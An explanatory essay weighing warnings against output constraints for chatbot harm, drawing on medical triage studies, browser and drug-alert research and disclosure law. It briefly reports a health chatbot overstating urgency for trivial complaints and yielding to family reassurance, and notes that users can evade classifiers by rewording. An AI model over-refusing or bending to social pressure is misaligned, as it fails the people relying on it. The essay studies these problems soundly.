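# Warning users or constraining outputs: two ways to limit harm from chatbots

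## What warning and constraining each require

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and other widely used chatbots run on large language models, which learn to generate text from huge quantities of examples. These chatbots sometimes give fluent, confident answers that are wrong. A company that wants to limit the resulting harm can warn people or restrict the program, and a legislature can require either. Disclosure means telling users about a risk or a fact, such as that the chatbot makes mistakes, is not a doctor or is not human, and leaving the decision to them. An output constraint is anything that stops, changes or withholds a system's output or actions before they take effect.

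A 36-year-old man with asthma who is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief should go to an emergency department. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, put this case to ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They tested 16 versions of the case, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. In 15, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers added test results, the tool identified a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

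The tool understated the urgency in 33 of 64 emergency responses, but those 64 covered only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. It made no such error in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three general chatbots in July 2026 on 50 high-risk questions about breathing and the lungs. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The two teams used different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

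A generic warning, which is the same for every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", would leave the bad advice on the screen of the man with asthma. He would have to work out for himself that this answer was one of the mistakes. A targeted warning is attached to a particular answer or action because that one is doubtful or dangerous. Here it might state that breathlessness which an inhaler does not relieve can be an emergency. An output constraint would keep the advice to wait from reaching him. A good one would also replace that advice with "go to the emergency department now", since a bare refusal would leave him unaware of the danger.

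### The forms each strategy takes

Both strategies come in several forms, and each form depends on something else going right.

| Strategy | Form | In the asthma case | What still has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Terms of use | The contract states that the tool gives no medical advice | He reads the contract and remembers it |
| Disclosure | Generic warning | A line under the chat box states that answers may be wrong | He applies it to this answer |
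| Disclosure | Statement of identity | The tool states that it is not a doctor, or not human | He decides to ask a doctor |
| Disclosure | Sources and marks of uncertainty | The answer links to a guideline or flags its doubtful parts | He opens the guideline and reads it correctly |
| Disclosure | Targeted warning | A banner on this answer lists signs of an emergency | Software detects the danger, and he heeds the banner |
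| Disclosure | Permission prompt | The system asks before it books an appointment two days away | He sees that two days is too long |
| Constraint | Trained refusal or abstention | The model declines to judge urgency | The training holds for his wording, and he seeks help elsewhere |
| Constraint | Classifier on outputs | A second model reads the draft answer and blocks it | The classifier recognizes the danger |
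| Constraint | Check before display | Software or a clinician compares the draft with a guideline | The guideline covers his case |
| Constraint | Limits on tools | The system has no means of booking or cancelling medical visits | The company foresaw the dangerous action |
| Constraint | Legal prohibition | A law forbids chatbots to give this kind of advice | The company complies, using one of the other constraints |

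Permission prompts and limits on tools concern agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands, sending email or buying things. A permission prompt asks the user to approve an agent's action before it happens. It belongs with disclosure rather than constraint, even though it halts the agent, because the user still decides, and a user who approves everything out of habit gets no protection from it. A classifier is a model that sorts outputs or actions into allowed and blocked. Abstention is when a model outputs "I don't know" instead of a guess. It is mainly a remedy for hallucination, which is plausible output that is false or has no basis in its claimed source.

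*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people handle wrong answers from AI, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates system-side responses, which improve the answer before the user sees it, from user-side responses, which try to change what the user does with it. Some user-side responses are mandated disclosures, notices that the law requires a business to give. The European Union's AI Act, for example, includes a duty to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable.

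The distinction between warning and constraining is less clear for targeted warnings, because the system has to detect which answers need one. ChatGPT Health had such a warning for suicidal users, a banner linking to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the plain description but in none of the 16 responses to a version that added normal laboratory results, although the results had no bearing on his risk. Targeted warnings therefore depend on reliable detection, and a company with a reliable detector could often use it to change the answer itself.

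### The steps from notice to changed action

A warning can prevent harm only through what its reader does. For the man with asthma, there are five steps. The percentages below are invented, and each is a share of the people who completed the previous step.

1. He notices the warning: 80%.
2. He doubts this particular answer: 60%.
3. He checks it: 60%.
4. His check succeeds, and he learns that the answer is wrong: 70%.
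5. He acts differently and goes to the hospital: 75%.

Although each step succeeds at least 60% of the time, the warning protects only about 15 people in 100 (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.15). If everyone noticed the warning, it would protect about 19. Even if every step succeeded 90% of the time, it would protect only about 59.

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. This is called warning fatigue, and a generic warning is prone to it because it accompanies every harmless answer as well as the rare harmful one. The warning also has to make users doubt answers that sound expert. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that assertive phrasing, citations and orderly structure signal expertise whether or not the content is right. They add that people short of time or attention may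 accept an answer because judging it would take more effort than they can spare. Marketing also discourages doubt. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the organization that posts the disclaimer also promotes the product as reliable.

Verification means checking an answer against another source, and a user's attempt to do this may fail. The man might ask a relative, who tells him that he looks fine. The same reassurance can also sway the chatbot, which makes the check less useful. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks from family or friends playing down the symptoms, the tool's recommendation shifted in 13% of borderline responses, compared with 3% without the remarks. Slightly more than half of all the shifts were toward less urgent care. The last step concerns reliance, which means acting on an answer or letting it change a decision. Even if the man learns that the advice was doubtful,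 he may still stay at home because it is late and the hospital is far away.

The five steps leave out an important possibility, which is that people can reject an answer without checking it. Blanchard and colleagues note this, and for a frightened patient it may be the sensible course. In the invented example, 19 people in 100 doubt the answer but never check it. If a quarter of them went to the hospital anyway, the warning would protect about 20 people in 100 instead of 15. Doubt alone helps most when the safe action is obvious and easy, and much less when the user needs the right answer in order to act.

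Nobody can yet replace the invented percentages with measured ones. Nearly all the studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly, so a warning that failed in an experiment could have failed at any step. Across those studies, generic warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Links to sources, by contrast, made checking easier and were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. In one experiment, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the system tends to fail. Explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

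### A break-even rule

Constraints also fail, and two rates measure how often. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs or actions that a human or automatic safeguard lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it blocks. A warning blocks nothing, so a fair comparison has to count the good answers that a constraint blocks as a disadvantage.

Suppose a share *p* of answers is harmful, and each one that a user acts on causes a loss *L*. Warned users catch a share *w* of the harmful answers. A constraint catches a share *c*, so its miss rate is 1 − *c*, but it also blocks a share *f* of the good answers, each worth *V*. The average loss per answer is then:

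- with the warning, *p*(1 − *w*)*L*;
- with the constraint, *p*(1 − *c*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fV*.

Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. The constraint does better when

*p*(*c* − *w*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*fV*.

The left side is the extra harm the constraint prevents, and the right side is the value of the good answers it blocks. In an example, again with invented numbers, 2% of answers are harmful. Warned users catch 15% of those, as in the five steps above. The constraint catches 90% of them but also blocks 5% of good answers, and each good answer is worth 10. If a harmful answer causes a loss of 1,000, the left side is 15 and the right side is 0.49, so the constraint is much better. If the loss is only 20, the sides are 0.30 and 0.49, so the warning is better. The two sides are equal at a loss of about 33, a little over three times the value of a good answer.

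That threshold depends heavily on how common harmful answers are. At 2%, the constraint blocks nearly three good answers for every harmful one because good answers are so much more common. If one answer in a thousand were harmful and everything else stayed the same, the constraint would be worthwhile only when the loss exceeded 666. A company can lower the threshold by applying the constraint only to topics where harmful answers cluster, such as sudden breathlessness. It can estimate *c* and *f* by running the constraint on examples that people have already labelled, as developers of coding agents do, but estimating *w* requires an experiment on people.

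The rule leaves out the time that warned users spend checking answers. Suppose they check one answer in five and each check counts as a loss of 1. That adds 0.20 to the left side, and in the low-stakes case the total becomes 0.50 against 0.49, just enough to reverse the result. The rule also ignores the good answers that warned users reject. Some users surely do reject good answers, since one experiment in the review by Blanchard and colleagues found that a standing disclaimer and two other measures could reduce overreliance but generally left people no better at telling good advice from bad. Finally, the rule doesn't cover using both strategies at once. In the high-stakes example, adding a warning to the constraint would reduce the loss by a further 0.30 per answer if the warning still caught 15% of what the constraint missed.

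### Why engineers and courts put design first

Safety engineers settled on an order of preference long before chatbots. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance on workplace hazards from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, ranks five kinds of measure by their general effectiveness:

1. elimination, such as ceasing to use a toxic chemical;
2. substitution, such as replacing solvent-based inks with plant-based ones;
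3. engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation;
4. administrative controls, such as training and job rotation;
5. personal protective equipment, such as respirators and hard hats.

The upper three rank higher because they control the hazard with little human action, while the lower two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A warning is an administrative control because it works only if people read it and act on it, and it can fail at any of the five steps.

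The ranking applies imperfectly to chatbots. A metal guard over a blade stops every hand, but a classifier stops only most of what it should, and a user may get past it by rewording a request. According to the CDC, the most effective engineering controls keep users from interfering with them and do not make the work harder. A constraint that blocks one good answer in twenty does not meet that standard. The case for putting design first therefore holds only for constraints that work, and a poor classifier does not outrank a good warning merely because it is automatic.

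The European Union's AI Act sets a similar order. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires a provider of a high-risk AI system first to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for the risks that remain, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to the organizations that deploy the system. The act will take full effect in 2028, after amendments in 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

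US product liability law reached a matching rule through cases about machines and tires. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts may choose whether to adopt it. Section 2 treats a design as defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Under comment l to that section, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out must do so, and may not rely instead on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. The reasons given in the comment resemble the five steps: a warning may not reach users, and those who receive it may be inattentive or not motivated to follow it. Where no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

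The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) illustrates the rule. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A clear, prominent label on the tire, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, prohibited mounting it on a 16.5-inch rim. But Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim, so he believed the rim was also 16 inches and thought the label did not apply to him. Competitors had been using a stronger design for the wire that holds a tire to its rim since the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it a year after making this tire. The court upheld the jury's finding of a defect.

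Goodrich had relied on comment j in the previous Restatement, which let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning, and treated a product as not defective if it was safe when the warning was followed. The Texas Supreme Court refused to follow comment j, but it did not make warnings irrelevant. A jury may weigh them with other factors. The injured person must show that the safety gained from the other design would foreseeably outweigh its expense and other drawbacks, including any loss of usefulness, which is close to the break-even rule. Lawyers elsewhere still debate the conflict between the two comments, as in *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether a warning can cure a dangerous design.

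The European Union's new liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), is blunter, stating in its preamble that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe and that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts judging whether a product is defective are also to allow for foreseeable misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), but whether it covers what a chatbot says is less certain. People in the United States are already suing chatbot companies over allegedly unsafe designs, and the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* leaves open whether similar claims could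 succeed under the directive.

### What a warning preserves

The case for warning users rests on more than its low cost, because warnings leave people free to choose. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014), a study of risky products in American law, lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that may sometimes outweigh safety. People have a right to engage in risky activities and to buy dangerous products, and public policy favors a wide range of goods, including some that are cheaper and less safe. Similarly, under European Union law, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

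Constraining a chatbot often limits users' access to information. A person who lives hours from a hospital may want to know what a blood oxygen reading of 93% means. A chatbot constrained to answer every question about breathlessness with "go to the emergency department" fails that person. It would also fail a nurse writing a training exercise and a novelist trying to describe a plausible asthma attack. The company that designs a constraint has to decide for all of them in advance, knowing little about any of them, whereas a warning leaves room for uses the company didn't anticipate. Excess caution is also an error. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency in 65% of responses about complaints that needed no doctor, and a constraint that pushed every answer toward more medical care would make that worse.

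Mistakes are also harder to notice when outputs are constrained. A user can ignore a foolish warning but may never learn that a chatbot withheld a correct answer.

Still, people can choose whether to take a risk only if they know about it. If the same notice appears under a recipe and under advice about breathlessness, it does not help readers tell which answer to distrust. A targeted warning serves autonomy better, because the man with asthma would still get the answer and see why it might be dangerous, and he could still decide to stay at home.

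## Warnings before chatbots: browsers, hospital alerts and the fine print

Web browsers warned people about dangerous sites long before chatbots existed, and browser makers could count how many people heeded the warnings. Browsers show a malware warning when a site is on a list of those that infect visitors' computers, and a phishing warning when it is on a list of those that trick visitors, for example by posing as a bank to steal passwords. A site proves its identity with a digital certificate, which lets the browser set up an encrypted connection using the SSL protocol or its successor, TLS. The browser shows a certificate warning if the certificate has expired, names a different site or comes from an unknown issuer. Someone may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have made a mistake, and the browser usually cannot determine which.

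Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded 25.4 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome in the spring and summer of 2013, using data from people who shared usage statistics with the browser makers. In everyday browsing, five of the six warnings kept most users from continuing to the site. Many security specialists had believed that users ignored such warnings, because participants in laboratory studies often had. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

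| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The laboratory results were probably too pessimistic. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Accuracy may explain part of the difference between the warnings. The list behind the malware and phishing warnings almost never included a harmless site, whereas an earlier study had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off false certificate warnings. But accuracy does not explain why Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users did. Some of that gap may come from how the browsers counted. Firefox stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit.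 A person who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked faulty connections to PayPal, Twitter and some other important sites outright, so its figures left out the cases where users might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

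Extra clicks seemed to deter few people. Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, but 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. People may decide once, when they first see the warning, and then make however many clicks the decision requires.

### Obedience without understanding

Google's security team then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The team wanted people to understand the danger, and hoped at least to steer those who did not toward leaving the site. They replaced the technical terms with a plain statement that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit card numbers. They also made the button for leaving bright blue and moved the link for continuing behind another link marked "Advanced".

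In a field experiment on test versions of Chrome, people turned back at 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with new wording in the old layout, and 58.3% of those with both new wording and a new layout. When Google released the redesign to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone cannot explain the gain.

Understanding improved much less. The team asked people which of two things might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email: their computer might get malware, or a hacker might read their email. The second answer is right, and 37.7% chose it with Chrome's old text. With the new text 49.2% did, which is about what guessing would produce. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, most people chose "all of the above" from a list that included documents on their own computer.

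This complicates the argument that warnings protect people's freedom to choose. The redesigned warning left both options open, but nearly all of its effect came from a layout that promoted one and played down the other. The survey answers suggest that many of the people it steered did not know what they were avoiding. In that respect, it worked like a mild constraint. It also had the main drawback of a constraint, because anyone who turned back from a harmless site lost a visit they had wanted to make. The researchers could not count these cases because they could not tell real attacks from false alarms.

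### Removing the option to proceed

Websites can also have browsers remove the option to continue past a certificate warning. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, Jackson and Barth, 2012) is the standard that defines the setting for this. A site using HSTS instructs the browser to use only secure connections for a stated period. During that period, the browser converts every insecure link to the site into a secure one. If anything is wrong with the certificate, the browser ends the connection and should give the user no option to continue. The rule is this strict because a single click past a warning may give an attacker the cookie that keeps the user logged in, and the attacker can then use the site in the user's name.

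The setting has drawbacks. If a company applies it to its whole domain and one part lacks a working certificate, visitors cannot reach that part. An attacker who turns the setting on for a site that has no secure version can block its visitors. The setting also doesn't protect a browser's first visit to a site, because the browser has not yet received the instruction. Browser makers can fix this by shipping the browser with a list of sites that use the setting. By 2013, users could not bypass a fifth of the certificate warnings in Chrome, compared with 1% in Firefox, largely because Chrome came with such a list.

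HSTS turns a warning into a constraint in cases where false alarms should be rare. A site's owner opts in and becomes responsible for keeping the certificates in order. Owners who fail lose visitors, so they have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. In the break-even rule, opting in keeps down *f*, the share of harmless cases that the constraint blocks. If browsers had treated every site this way in 2013, they would have blocked a great many harmless sites with faulty certificates.

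Google has since made a similar change for sites that have no encryption at all. For years Chrome put the words "Not Secure" next to their addresses. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, argue that this label was inadequate because people could overlook it and because it never appeared when an insecure address instantly forwarded them to another page. Worst, it appeared only after the browser had exposed their data. By October 2026, Chrome was asking all users for permission before making such a connection.

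Google could hardly have introduced this warning ten years earlier, when most of the web was insecure. It would have appeared constantly, nearly always about a harmless page. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), secure connections rose from 30–45% of page visits in 2015 to 95–99% by around 2020. Chrome still limits how often the warning appears. It does not ask repeatedly about an insecure site that the user visits regularly, and it makes an exception for private addresses such as a home router's settings page. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Users can still choose to continue, as they can with coding agents' permission prompts, so the warning is a form of disclosure.

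### Fatigue and false alarms

Showing warnings less often also helps to prevent warning fatigue. Akhawe and Felt found signs of this fatigue in 2013. The most common certificate error, an unknown issuer, was the one Chrome users clicked through fastest and most often, at 81.8%, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. But people also ignore warnings with good reason, because the warnings are usually wrong. A new design may help people who have tired of a warning, but those who have correctly learned that it is unreliable have no reason to heed it until it becomes more accurate.

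In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and fell further with more repeats. In *Users Aren’t (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a similar but milder decline for pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that the decline reflects how the brain works rather than carelessness.

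*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested behavior as well as brain activity, because less brain activity does not necessarily mean worse decisions. For three weeks, 102 students chose, installed and reviewed phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos. Over the three weeks, the share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55% among students whose permission warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among students whose warnings kept changing color, layout or animation.

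None of the warnings about risky apps was a false alarm under the instructions the students had received. They may have learned that ignoring a warning did no harm, but that was equally true of both groups, so the 21-point gap at the end suggests fatigue. The fatigue developed even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day. A day without warnings restored some of their caution, but not enough to stop the decline.

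Hospitals are a harder case because fatigue and false alarms occur together there. Prescribing software alerts a doctor who orders two drugs that may interact badly. The December 2025 review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. The review attributes such rates to clinicians becoming desensitized.

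However, much of this overriding is reasonable. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a study of a large teaching hospital, counted 38,409 alerts about interactions that the software classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2%. The software raised false alarms because it checked for interactions over too long a period and did not use information about the individual patient, such as heart test results. One pairing of two types of blood thinner produced half of the alerts.

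An override also doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the alert. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of alerts. But in 60% of those overrides, the doctors said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. They may not have done so, since choosing a reason from a menu takes only a moment.

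Some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often in a group of American primary care practices. About 68% were appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks that included heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. False alarms probably contribute to these mistakes too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss important alerts.

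Doctors respond much better to alerts that take account of the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of a decline from fatigue. They accepted 96% of alerts when the patient had not taken such painkillers before, but only 40% when the patient had. Prescribers seem to have been using judgment, since a patient who has already taken the drug without trouble is probably at less risk.

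Removing bad alerts can also help. The December 2025 review describes a medical center whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by three quarters, and clinicians then accepted more of them.

### Why people ignore required notices

A drug alert at least appears while the doctor is deciding. Many of the notices that laws require arrive in long documents that people have little reason to open. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, examine the use of such notices across American law, from loan terms and privacy policies to consent forms for surgery. They argue that the method usually fails because lawmakers, businesses and readers all have to do difficult things well. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

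1. Lawmakers choose disclosure too readily. After a scandal they are under pressure to act, and a notice costs the government little and provokes little opposition. They keep adding notices and rarely repeal any.
2. Businesses have to turn a broad duty into a text. A complete text is long and technical, while a short one leaves out things that matter to somebody.
3. Readers have no time. Even if each notice were short, together they would take more hours than anyone has.
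4. Many of those who do read lack the background to understand. The terms of a mortgage mean little to someone who does not know how interest accumulates.
5. Those who understand may still not use the information, because people often dislike making complicated decisions and prefer to follow advice.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can do harm. Lawmakers who require a notice may feel they have dealt with the problem and pass over a stronger remedy. A business can point to the notice when a customer complains. Disclosure also disproportionately benefits well-educated people, who need the least protection.

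Evidence for the third step is strong. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. This also weakens the common defense of fine print that a few careful readers keep sellers honest for everyone else, because a seller has little to fear from losing one customer in a thousand.

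In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) found that simpler privacy notices had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they revealed. They showed people one of several notices, including versions that followed expert advice on simplification and one in the style of a warning label, and then asked them for sensitive personal information. The redesigned Chrome warning had also done little to improve understanding, but its layout made the safe choice prominent, whereas privacy notices don't usually recommend a choice.

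Disclosure can even make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of people who had received no disclosure. The advisers may have felt that the disclosure entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. This was a laboratory game about a conflict of interest, which differs from an admission that a product makes mistakes. But a company that has posted a notice might likewise feel less obliged to improve its product.

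### Restaurant grades and labels on false posts

For years, the leading example of disclosure that worked was Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C after each inspection. Customers see the grade at the door, understand it immediately and can eat somewhere else. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores improved, that customers began to favor cleaner restaurants, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Restaurants had a reason to clean up whether or not any particular customer looked at the grade.

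A later re-analysis did not support the health benefit. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other counties in Southern California showed the same drop without changing their grading. The re-analysis does not refute the finding that customers noticed the grades, but the best-known case of disclosure improving public health is no longer good evidence that disclosure can do so.

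There is better evidence for warning labels on false social media posts. In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), Martel and Rand reviewed research on labels that platforms attach to posts fact-checkers have found false. They concluded that the labels reduce both belief and sharing, by amounts that depend on the design and the content. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), they pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 Americans and found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28% and sharing by 25%. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 13% and 17%. Participants in these survey experiments only stated what they would share, so the effects on real platforms could differ.

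*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which some people saw a general warning about misleading articles and others saw tags on particular false headlines. Both reduced belief in false headlines, but only the general warning also reduced belief in true ones. A tag reading "Rated false" worked better than one reading "Disputed", which leaves readers to decide for themselves whether the headline is true.

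Specific labels may have their own side effect, because readers can assume that unlabelled posts have been checked. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false ones without warnings. Clayton and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it. If it is real, it matters most where fact-checkers reach only a small share of false posts, and it would also apply to a chatbot that flagged only some of its doubtful answers.

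### What made some warnings work

A warning doesn't always have to interrupt people to work, and interrupting them isn't enough. Doctors override most of the drug alerts that interrupt them, while labels on false posts have an effect even though they don't stop anyone from sharing the posts. Interruption matters most when the harm follows immediately, because a label that appears after an attacker has read someone's data is useless to that person.

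Specificity and accuracy matter more. Malware warnings, gene-based drug alerts and fact-checkers' labels each concern one site, patient or post, and people can usually trust them. Accuracy also keeps warnings rare, which helps prevent fatigue. These warnings differ in many other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but layout alone can't easily explain the contrast between two kinds of drug alert.

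The safe response also has to be easy. Leaving a web page or not sharing a post takes a second and requires no expertise, so Chrome's redesigned warning could work even on people who misunderstood it. A shopper who objects to a license agreement, by contrast, has to find another seller with better terms, and there may not be one. Similarly, someone who doubts a chatbot's answer often has to find a better source, which may not exist.

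According to Akhawe and Felt, browsers block a page when an attack is certain and show a warning that the user can bypass when the detection might be mistaken. Warnings are therefore for cases where there is good reason for suspicion but blocking would too often be a mistake.

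## The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes

ChatGPT's standing notice reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this wording in a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students.

Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. Feedback attributed to ChatGPT then argued for the diagnosis the student had rejected, and the student could switch. Only one group saw the notice, which was displayed prominently with the feedback. Students switched 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it.

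The notice had no visible effect, but the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The students gave ChatGPT's advice little weight whether or not they saw the notice. Weight of advice, a common measure, is 0 when people ignore advice and 1 when they adopt it fully. The students averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it further. If so, the trial provides little evidence about people who trust chatbots, who most need a warning.

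The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. Given a switching rate of 15.3% without the notice, students who saw it might switch anywhere between roughly 8% and 32% of the time, so the data are consistent with the notice either halving or doubling ChatGPT's influence.

A more serious limit is that the advice was not clearly wrong. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched made no obvious error. A test of whether a warning protects people has to include some advice that they should reject. Many students in the comparison group had also probably seen the same warning in ChatGPT itself, so the trial in effect measured what happens when people see it again.

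### Notices that give more detail

In a German experiment, 508 adults read a chat in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. One group also read a notice that gave a reason for doubt: the chatbot's data sources were unknown, and the quality of its answers might suffer. Both groups rated the chatbot's trustworthiness and the credibility of its answers almost the same. Inattention can't fully explain this, because leaving out the 55% of participants who failed a memory check about the data sources made no real difference. People's existing attitudes to chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the notice did. However, the chatbot's answers were correct, so a fall in trust would not have been an improvement.

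Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, had more success, at least with what people said they would do. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about a service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness. Half the participants also saw a row of source labels and a short panel under each answer. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or might not suit their circumstances, and recommended checking authoritative sources or asking a professional. On a seven-point scale, this group scored 4.72 for intention to verify, compared with 4.41 for the rest. The two groups' intention to rely on the answer was about the same (4.97 with the additions and 5.03 without).

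The only behavior the researchers recorded was whether participants opened a panel of source information that came after the questions. With the additions, 42% opened it, compared with 27% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Opening the panel was also a weak form of checking, because the labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and did not stand for real documents. Yu and colleagues also report better "trust calibration", but their index is the intention to rely minus the intention to verify, after standardizing both. It improves whenever people say they will check more, even if the answer is good. The study did not vary whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the additions helped people doubt the wrong ones.

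A notice can make people more doubtful of AI in general and still leave them believing a particular falsehood. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. A disclaimer may even reassure some readers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports that some respondents took one as a sign of honesty, but the survey included only 52 people, so this is weak evidence.

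### When caution costs good advice

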